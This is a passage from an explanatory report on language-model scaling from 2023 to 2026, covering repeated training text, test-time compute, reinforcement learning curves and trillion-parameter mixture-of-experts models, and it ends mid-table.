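Size still mattered among models of the same generation. Meta's April 2024 Llama 3 model, which had at most 70 billion parameters, scores 121 in Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, seven points below the 405-billion-parameter model released that July. The larger model also took far more compute to train, so its size alone may not account for the gap.

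## 2023 to 2026: scarce text, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much training text, and the supply of good text is limited. Large models are also expensive to run. From 2023, developers therefore looked for ways to improve models other than making them larger and collecting more text. They could train on the same text several times, let a finished model use more computation on each question, or add more reinforcement learning after pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token.

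### Repeating text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) extended the Chinchilla formula to repeated text. They noted that under the Chinchilla rule, a model the size of Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters) would need about 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text. Its developers had trained it on 270 billion tokens.

The team also cited a forecast that developers would use up high-quality English text by 2024. That year Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and Trinity Large was later trained on 17 trillion. Such totals can include code, other languages and text written by models, so they do not measure how much high-quality English text remains. Most other languages have several orders of magnitude less available text, and developers already face a shortage.

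Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters. The longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, and some runs made as many as 1,500 passes through their dataset. The team ran some experiments that added compute while keeping the amount of unique text fixed, and others that reduced the amount of unique text while keeping compute fixed. The largest model's final loss was only 0.5% higher after four passes through 44 billion tokens than after one pass through 178 billion unique tokens.

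Each further pass teaches the model less than the one before. If every pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the last, the total value is a geometric sum, which the team approximated as

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant that the experiments put at about 15. D′ is the amount of new text that would be worth as much, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, this gives:

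| Passes through the text | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens | Average value of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 93% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 66% |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion | 37% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.6 trillion | Approaches 0% |

Training on the same text for up to four passes is almost as good as training on new text, and further passes bring useful gains up to about 16. No amount of repetition is worth more than a dataset 16 times the size of the original.

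The team added a similar correction for parameters, because a model that is very large for its dataset also gains less from each extra parameter. In their fit, extra parameters lose value faster than extra passes. A developer short of text should therefore spend most additional compute on more passes, whereas the Chinchilla rule splits it evenly between parameters and training tokens. To test this, the researchers trained two models with equal compute on 25 billion unique tokens. The one that followed their rule had 27% fewer parameters and reached a lower loss.

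The formula has no term for harm from repetition, although some runs got worse. With 44 passes, for example, the loss started to rise midway through training. The results also cover only the case where a whole dataset is repeated evenly. Hernandez and colleagues had found that repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model clearly worse.

Computer code can replace some of the missing text. Muennighoff and colleagues filled up to half of an 84-billion-token training set with Python code and saw no drop in the average score on 19 language tasks. They suggest doubling a dataset with code and training on it four times, which they expect to work about as well as eight times as much new text. Under the Chinchilla rule, eight times as many tokens go with about 64 times as much compute, so repetition and code could support much larger training runs, but only until compute budgets grow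 by that factor.

Diffusion models, which learn to restore tokens hidden throughout a passage, may get more out of repeated text than ordinary language models do. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared the two using the same framework and found that diffusion models did better when text was scarce. A plausible reason is that each pass can hide different tokens, so the model gets a new problem from the same passage. Research on repetition continued in 2026 with *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, on reusing text from particular fields, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, on the value of repeated tokens over many passes.

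### Many attempts at one question

A finished model can also improve its results by using more compute to answer. In the simplest method, the model answers the same question many times. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, 100 attempts will include a right answer 99.4% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, they will include one only 1% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore help most with questions the model can already answer occasionally.

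The system must still choose which answer to give. It can take the most common one, or use a verifier, a second model that estimates whether an answer is right. Some verifiers score each step of a solution, which lets the system drop an unpromising attempt early and use its compute on better ones. The model can also write its attempts one after another, revising the previous attempt each time.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues compared these methods on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise answers and, separately, to score steps. Easy questions gained most from revision, since the first attempt was often nearly right. On hard questions, a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked better, because the model sometimes needed a different approach. When the researchers chose the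 mixture according to difficulty, 64 answers did as well as the best of 256 independent ones.

Revision also turned about 38% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones at the next step, so the researchers had to select the best answer from the whole series instead of taking the last.

### Thinking time against model size

Snell and colleagues then asked whether a developer should spend extra compute on a larger model or on longer answers from a small one. Suppose the larger model has M times as many parameters and trains on the same text. Its training and inference costs are both M times as high. If the developer builds the smaller model and spends the difference on inference, that model can generate

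M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens ÷ inference tokens)

times as many tokens per question. The 3 is the ratio of training to inference compute per token, 6N to 2N. For a model 14 times larger, the formula gives:

| Inference tokens per training token | How many times as many tokens the smaller model can generate |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

When few people use a model, the compute saved in training is enough to let it reason for a very long time. There is much less compute to shift from training to inference when many people use the model, because inference already takes up most of the total.

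The small model with extra reasoning generally beat the model 14 times its size on easy and medium questions, especially with light use. The larger model was usually better on hard questions or with heavy use, and extra reasoning barely helped on the hardest questions.

Several choices favoured the small model in this comparison. The larger model gave a single answer without extra reasoning. It was also trained on the same text as the small model, although part of its compute would have been better used to train on more text. The researchers judged each question's difficulty from 2,048 attempts and did not count the compute those attempts used. The finding that larger models do better on hard questions is therefore more secure than the finding that small ones do better on easy questions.

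Later work made the possible savings look even larger. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, a set of 500 of these problems, when the smaller model had enough test-time compute and a suitable method. But the best method depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the verifier. The verifier is itself a model, so the whole system can be much larger than the small model's parameter count suggests. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems and likewise found that no method was always best, although the best available score rose with compute.

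### o1 and long written reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first failed. Snell and colleagues had needed separate training and selection methods to get useful revisions, whereas o1 revised its work within a single chain of thought.

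OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for high-school students. One showed accuracy rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other with the time the model spent thinking. Both had logarithmic compute axes, so each fixed gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. OpenAI left the numbers off those axes.

Sampling many answers still helped, even after the model had learned to reason at length.

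| Model and method | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 12% |
| o1, one answer | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 according to a learned score | 93% |

A model's score in a programming contest can depend heavily on which of its programs are submitted. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when the system used a selection strategy, compared with an average of 156 when submissions were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The model could often write a good enough program but could not reliably identify it among its attempts.

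The gains were much smaller outside subjects that need long reasoning. With one answer per question, o1 scored 90.8% on MMLU and GPT-4o scored 88.0%, though GPT-4o's high score also left less room for improvement. On some writing tasks, people did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o.

### Choosing size, text and attempts together

A developer who knows that users will sample many answers might want to train a different model from the start. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

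L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here k is the number of attempts, and L depends on the probability that at least one of them is right. The developer has separate compute budgets for training, which uses 6ND, and inference, which uses 2Nk for each token of an answer. Halving the model's size therefore allows twice as many training tokens and twice as many attempts.

The best size is the one at which the harm from removing 1% of the parameters equals the combined benefit of the extra text and attempts:

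α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β + γ × G/k^γ

Without the last term, this is the Chinchilla condition. The extra term favors a larger parameter term, and therefore a smaller model. Sardana and colleagues had reached a similar recommendation by counting the tokens a model would process for its users. In their calculation, more use only added to the compute required, whereas here further attempts also improve the result.

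Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They set the inference budget at the compute a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one attempt, which is enough for ten attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model or 70 by a 1-billion-parameter model. The best models were much smaller than they would be under the Chinchilla rule and were trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Under a second formula, which predicts accuracy instead of loss, the best models were even more overtrained.

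The team tested this by training new overtrained models, which did beat models trained at the Chinchilla ratio. The overtrained models were still better after fine-tuning, although they were harder to fine-tune.

These results are convincing for small models and easy questions. The team chose its eight tasks to suit models with less than a billion parameters, then extrapolated to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its measure also counts a success if any attempt is right, which matches real use only when something can identify the right attempt. A reliable test can do this for a program, but there is usually no such check for an essay or a medical opinion. By contrast, experiments by Snell and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better for hard questions.

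### A curve for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning at first used little compute compared with pre-training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers mainly scaled pre-training from 2020 to 2023, and that reinforcement learning for chains of thought became a new focus in 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3.

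Those two figures come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), in which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues wanted to make reinforcement learning as predictable as pre-training. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training then made successful solutions more likely. Every 100 updates, the researchers measured the model's accuracy on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training.

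They described the results with a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In the longest run, B was about 1.7. At that value, the model has made 91% of its possible gain at four times C_mid and 98% at ten times, so further training adds very little.

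The usual alternative is a power law, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a fitted constant. The two curves are nearly identical when compute is far above C_mid, but the power law falls without limit as compute shrinks, so researchers have to discard the early measurements to fit it. The longest run provided only about 75 measurements for the fit. That run levelled off near 65%, and Khatri and colleagues compared the ceilings that the two curves predicted for it.

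| Curve | Ceiling from hours 1,500 to 50,000 | Ceiling from hours 5,000 to 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 100% | 74% |
| Sigmoid | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The sigmoid also accurately predicted the rest of the run, from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. In another test, the researchers fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, and it stayed accurate up to 45,000.

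The ceiling depends on how the developer trains the model. More precise arithmetic in the final layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and larger batches also raised it. Other choices, such as how to average the errors, mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, which is the practical reason for fitting a curve before using the full compute budget.

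These forecasts are narrower than the Chinchilla formula. Each curve describes one model and one set of training problems, and gives no rule for dividing compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The problems used to measure performance also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME improved too, but the curve does not forecast performance on unfamiliar kinds of work.

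*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the sigmoid with a simpler formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the training data very well. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. The paper notes that most runs are too short to reach the plateau, which explains why a formula with no ceiling can fit them. The simpler formula must eventually fail, because a score cannot exceed 100%. A good fit to a short run therefore does not show how much improvement is left.

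### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's releases in 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning was changing how developers used their compute. GPT-4.5 appeared in February and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT trained with less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had not published the training compute for either model.

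Epoch AI attributed this to better returns from post-training, the stages that follow pre-training, including reinforcement learning. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimated that with the new reasoning methods, a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training would perform about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind. Epoch AI warned that the saving was a rough estimate and varied between benchmarks.

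OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments, more problems to train on and more time, while Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, but Epoch AI was unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

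The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion that year to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even if its final run used less. Epoch AI expected the pattern to be temporary and predicted GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

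Some observers took GPT-4.5 as evidence that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. By the article's calculation, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the earlier pattern of growth.

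The blogger tmychow disputes that reading in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Meta released eight Llama 3 text models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because the methods changed little between them, tmychow could use them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. When tmychow extended that trend from GPT-4 to ten times as much pre-training compute, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected. On this view, large pre-training runs still worked, but developers had found cheaper improvements elsewhere.

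This is a reasonable answer to the claim that scaling had failed, but it does not show that returns had not diminished. GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4, so better data and methods probably account for some of its improvement, in which case the extra compute contributed less than the comparison suggests. A disappointing model can also be on trend, because under a power law ten times the compute brings only small gains.

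### The cost of the new methods

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that the newer methods will not replace the progress that once came from pre-training. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts. A 100-fold increase in thinking compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs about a 10,000-fold increase in compute to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in thinking compute.

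His own readings give a somewhat smaller number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,000 times the compute. In a later chart for o1 and o3, accuracy rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,000 times for the same gain. The rounding makes little difference, because both figures are far above 100.

Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. Ord cites estimates that matching the improvement from such a step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. By his rule, matching it with reinforcement learning would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

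Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as high. Ord took a chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to mean that the two costs were equal for its Grok 4 in July 2025, and thought the other leading developers were close to that point.

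That would leave longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into better results. A developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time the model is used, and a model that writes 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much to run. Ord fears that "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, but questions whether the high cost will last. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Epoch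 AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and better methods can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, for example, the method they recommend improved more than twice as fast as an older one on comparable tests, though these experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did.

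The doubts about the charts are well founded, and 10,000 should not be treated as a constant. Falling prices weaken only part of Ord's argument, because they help people who can wait for an ability to become cheap, but a developer trying to do something no model has done before still pays the initial price. Epoch AI adds that cheap distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so measured price falls may overstate the real ones.

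Epoch AI and Ord disagree less than they appear to about the end of easy growth in post-training. A month before Ord, Epoch AI had written that post-training would soon take up so much of the budget that its growth could not continue for much more than a year. It expected developers to return to larger total training runs, while Ord expected them to rely on more inference.

Khatri and colleagues' results support Epoch AI's expectation on one point. With the same training method, Llama 4 Scout had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model, and surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. If that holds for the largest models, better pre-training makes reinforcement learning more productive, and a comparison that treats the two as independent will understate the value of pre-training.

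## 2024 to 2026: open models above a trillion parameters

Developers of downloadable models went past a trillion parameters while the leading closed models were probably getting smaller. The Chinese company Moonshot AI presented a 1-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K2* (2025). A year later the company's product brand, Kimi (2026), announced K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use less than 4% of their parameters for each token.

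### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block of a dense layer with multiple experts, while attention stays the same. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token.

Trinity Large, from the start-up Arcee AI and two partners, is a convenient example because Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give all its main dimensions. Most of its layers have 256 experts, and a token passes through such a layer as follows:

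1. The token arrives from the attention step as a list of 3,072 numbers. The router holds a list of the same length for each expert and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1, according to how well the two lists match.
2. The router picks the four experts with the highest scores, after a small correction that keeps the experts equally busy.
3. Each of the four processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. With scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights would be 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%.
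4. One more expert, the shared expert, processes every token, and the layer adds its output too.

Each layer has its own router, and the next token may go to a different set of four experts. About 175 million such sets are possible in each layer. The router's lists are parameters that training adjusts along with the rest of the network, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts.

Each expert has three 3,072 × 3,072 matrices, for a total of 28.3 million parameters. The first six of the 60 layers have an ordinary feed-forward block instead of experts. These dimensions are enough to calculate the model's total and active parameter counts.

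| Part of Trinity Large | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts, 256 in each of 54 layers, 4 used | 391.4 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Shared experts, 1 in each of 54 layers | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Feed-forward blocks in the first 6 layers | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Attention in all 60 layers | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Embeddings and output layer | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
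| Total | 398.6 billion | 13.3 billion |

Arcee reports that its model has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. The routed experts contain 98% of the total, but the four chosen for each token supply less than half of the parameters it uses. Choosing one expert instead of four would only reduce the active parameters to about 8.7 billion, so a developer can reduce them only to a limited extent by choosing fewer experts.

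Trinity needs about 27 billion operations per token, a figure that depends on its active parameters. The memory it needs depends on its total parameters, because the next token might use any of the experts. At two bytes per parameter, the chips have to hold about 800 gigabytes.

One token uses only four of a layer's 256 experts, but a provider serving many users processes their tokens in batches. If the router spreads its choices evenly, a batch of 100 tokens uses about 79% of the experts (1 − (1 − 4/256)¹⁰⁰), and a batch of 300 uses about 99%. The chips then read nearly the whole model from memory, while each expert processes only a few tokens. Each expert receives 1/64 of the batch on average, so the provider needs a batch 64 times as large to do as much work per read of an expert's weights as it would with a dense block. This favours companies with many users and many connected chips.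 Kimi recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 accelerators.

### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without correction, a router may send too many tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the chips holding the overused experts delay the other chips. During Trinity's training, each group of eight chips divided the experts among them, with 32 per layer on each chip. An early training batch had about 100 million tokens, so an even split would have given each expert in a layer about 1.57 million tokens.

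Trinity addresses this with the correction in step 2. Each expert has a bias, a number added to its score when the router chooses experts but not when it weights their outputs. The training software raises the bias of experts that receive too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that receive too many.

The usual method changes every bias by the same fixed amount after each batch. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this contributed to the unstable routing in their first runs, because a bias that always moves by a full step can never settle on the right value. They replaced the fixed step with one that grows with the imbalance. An expert 50% below its fair share gets 76% of the maximum step, and one 5% below gets 10%. They also averaged the steps over time to reduce noise. The full run finished without any sudden jumps in the loss, but the new rule was one of several measures they took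 to stabilise training, so this does not show how much the rule helped.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports similar trouble with a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, whose loss spiked repeatedly during training. The spikes coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Restarting from an earlier point helped only temporarily. DeepSeek found two remedies, although it could not fully explain why they worked. One capped the extreme values. The other used a slightly older copy of the model's parameters to choose experts, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer changed in step. This second remedy made training about 20% slower while it was on, so DeepSeek used it only after a spike.

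Some designs avoid gradual adjustment. In DeepSeek's first three layers, a fixed rule assigns experts to each token based on its vocabulary entry. K3 calculates the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores.

### From the Switch Transformer to DeepSeek-V3

Mixture-of-experts models had already passed a trillion parameters in 2021. That January, Google researchers described the Switch Transformer, which had up to 1.6 trillion parameters and sent each token to a single expert. Google's GLaM followed in December with 1.2 trillion parameters, about 97 billion of which were active for each token.

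An early scaling law suggested that the approach had a limited future. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula whose basic form is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where L is the loss, N is the size of the model without its extra experts and E is the number of experts. The benefit of adding experts depends on b + c log N. In their fit b was negative and c was positive, so the benefit shrank as N grew and would eventually vanish.

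In their Chinchilla paper the same year, Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out a flaw in the study by Clark's team, which had trained all its models on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues had largely done in 2020. Extra parameters of any kind help a larger model less when it has too little data for its size, so the fading gains could have come from the fixed amount of data. In 2024, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues tested this by varying the length of training and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grew with scale.

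By then, mixture-of-experts models had also become practical to download. Mixtral 8x7B, released by the French company Mistral in late 2023, had 46.7 billion parameters and used 13 billion of them (28%) per token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion (5.5%) per token.

### Scaling laws for sparse models

Chinchilla's formula for dense models has two variables, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. A formula for mixture-of-experts models needs at least one more, because two models with the same total number of parameters can differ greatly in how many they use for each token.

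Krajewski and colleagues added expert size as a variable in these scaling laws. A developer can split each expert into several smaller ones and activate proportionally more of them, which leaves the total and active parameters unchanged but gives the router more combinations. They found that smaller experts usually lowered the loss, with diminishing returns. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) lists several later laws, including one by Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025) that covers both dense and mixture-of-experts models, and one by Tian and colleagues (2025) that relates expert size and the share of experts in use to compute. The paper also examines theoretically when extra experts mainly lower the loss curve by a constant factor without making it steeper.

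Samira Abnar and colleagues (2025) made sparsity itself a variable. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits their formula to new training runs:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and S is the sparsity, roughly the share of the model that stays idle for each token. The first two terms and the constant e come from the Chinchilla formula. The third term is the part of sparsity's effect that is the same at every model size, and the fourth is the part that changes as the model grows. S is zero for a dense model, so the formula then depends only on N and D.

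Papers define S differently, so their values are not interchangeable. Abnar and colleagues counted idle experts. Trinity uses 4 of its 256 routed experts, or 1.6%, but 3.3% of its parameters, because attention and the shared experts always run. The 2026 paper defines S differently from Abnar's team but finds the same pattern. It left the largest models out of the fit and used them to test its predictions.

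At each of five compute budgets, sparser designs had a larger optimal total parameter count, fewer active parameters and a lower loss. If only the number of operations matters, the sparsest design tested is therefore the best under this law. The law does not identify an ideal share of active parameters.

*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) finds that less sparse models perform better. This seems to contradict the previous finding because the two papers hold different things constant. A sparser model can have more total parameters for the same compute budget. When memory is fixed instead, the total can't grow, so leaving more of the model idle only reduces the computation spent on each token. A company short of training compute should therefore choose a sparser model than a company that has to fit its model on a few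 chips.

In the same paper, total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in performance between models, and active parameters alone explained 64%. Total parameters and sparsity together explained 98%. These percentages depend on which models the researchers chose to train, since whichever quantity varies more tends to explain more. They are still good evidence that neither count is enough by itself to predict performance.

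Text is another constraint, and it gets tighter as models become sparser. If a sparser design has half as many active parameters, the same compute can train it on twice as many tokens. Developers who lack that much new text have to repeat what they have. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when text is repeated. Its experiments held active parameters and training tokens constant while varying total parameters. The largest comparison was between a dense model with 1 billion parameters and a sparse one with 8.5 billion, of which 1 billion were active, each trained on 20 billion tokens. The finding that four passes through a text are almost as good as new text came from dense models, and it may overstate the value of repeated text for sparse ones.

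Sparse models also need different training settings. Badly chosen learning rates and batch sizes distorted the 2020 scaling laws, and they could distort these laws too. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) finds that, at a fixed sparsity, the best batch size follows a power law in training tokens and the best learning rate follows one in compute. The best values shift when sparsity changes, and the usual rules work poorly when the active fraction is as low as 1/64. The researchers tested their own rule on a model outside the range of their fit, with 12 billion parameters and 324 million active, and the rule came closer to the best settings than earlier ones did. Comparisons that use the same settings for every model could therefore make very sparse models look worse than they are.

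Developers can also depart from a scaling law for practical reasons. Arcee's smaller models followed the fine-grained approach, with eight active experts, but the company gave Trinity Large four larger ones because this made processing faster.

### Disclosed sizes

The makers of open models generally publish total and active parameters, and anyone who downloads the file can check the total.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training tokens |
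|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 15.5 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% | 17 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 32 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | – |
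| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 4.7% | – |

The token count for DeepSeek-V3 comes from a survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in October 2026, after three more weeks of training had improved its scores in coding and cyber defence.

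Moonshot says K3 was the first open model of its size and that the company's models were the largest open ones in nine of the twelve months before the launch. In July 2026, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that MiniMax, a competitor, was building a model with 2.7 trillion parameters and hoped to release it openly as early as the third quarter. Moonshot's next version, K3.1 Pro, kept K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and changed only the later stages of training.

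From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to K3 in July 2026, total parameters grew 4.2-fold and active parameters 2.8-fold, or about 2.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year. These rates depend heavily on which two models are compared. From K2 to K3, active parameters grew 3.3-fold and total parameters only 2.8-fold, so the trend towards sparser models did not continue in every release.

The dimensions in Kimi's model card for K3 help explain the model's high active share. K3 picks 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8%, in each of 92 layers. Its experts process vectors half as long as the model's full width, which halves the experts' size. If each expert has three matrices, like Trinity's, it holds 33 million parameters, and all the routed experts together hold about 2.72 trillion. The 16 chosen in each layer then total only about 49 billion across the model, less than half of the 104 billion active parameters. The other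 active parameters belong to parts that run for every token.

Moonshot estimates that K3's new design, together with better data and training methods, makes scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2. The estimate combines all these changes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from greater sparsity.

### Training compute

The formula C ≈ 6ND, with N as the active parameters, gives the following estimates for pre-training:

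- **Kimi K2:** 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- **DeepSeek-V4-Pro:** 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

K2 therefore took about 9 times as much compute as GPT-3, and V4-Pro about 31 times as much. K3's model card gives no token count, so its total cannot be calculated the same way. Each trillion training tokens, however, took about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the compute of GPT-3's entire training run.

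DeepSeek-V3's training time supports using only the active parameters in the formula, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s and cost about $5.5 million. Each chip therefore averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, a reasonable speed for an H800. If the formula used all 671 billion parameters, each chip would have needed to average about 6,000 trillion operations per second, roughly three times its maximum.

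Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from dense models, where total and active parameters are the same. It therefore doesn't show which count to use when judging whether a mixture-of-experts model has seen enough text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter, very close to Chinchilla's ratio, but on about 670 per active parameter, which would be extreme overtraining for a dense model.

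### What the additional parameters improve

DeepSeek tested three of its models straight after pre-training, under the same conditions.

| Test | V3.2, 671 billion total | V4-Flash, 284 billion total | V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, factual questions | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
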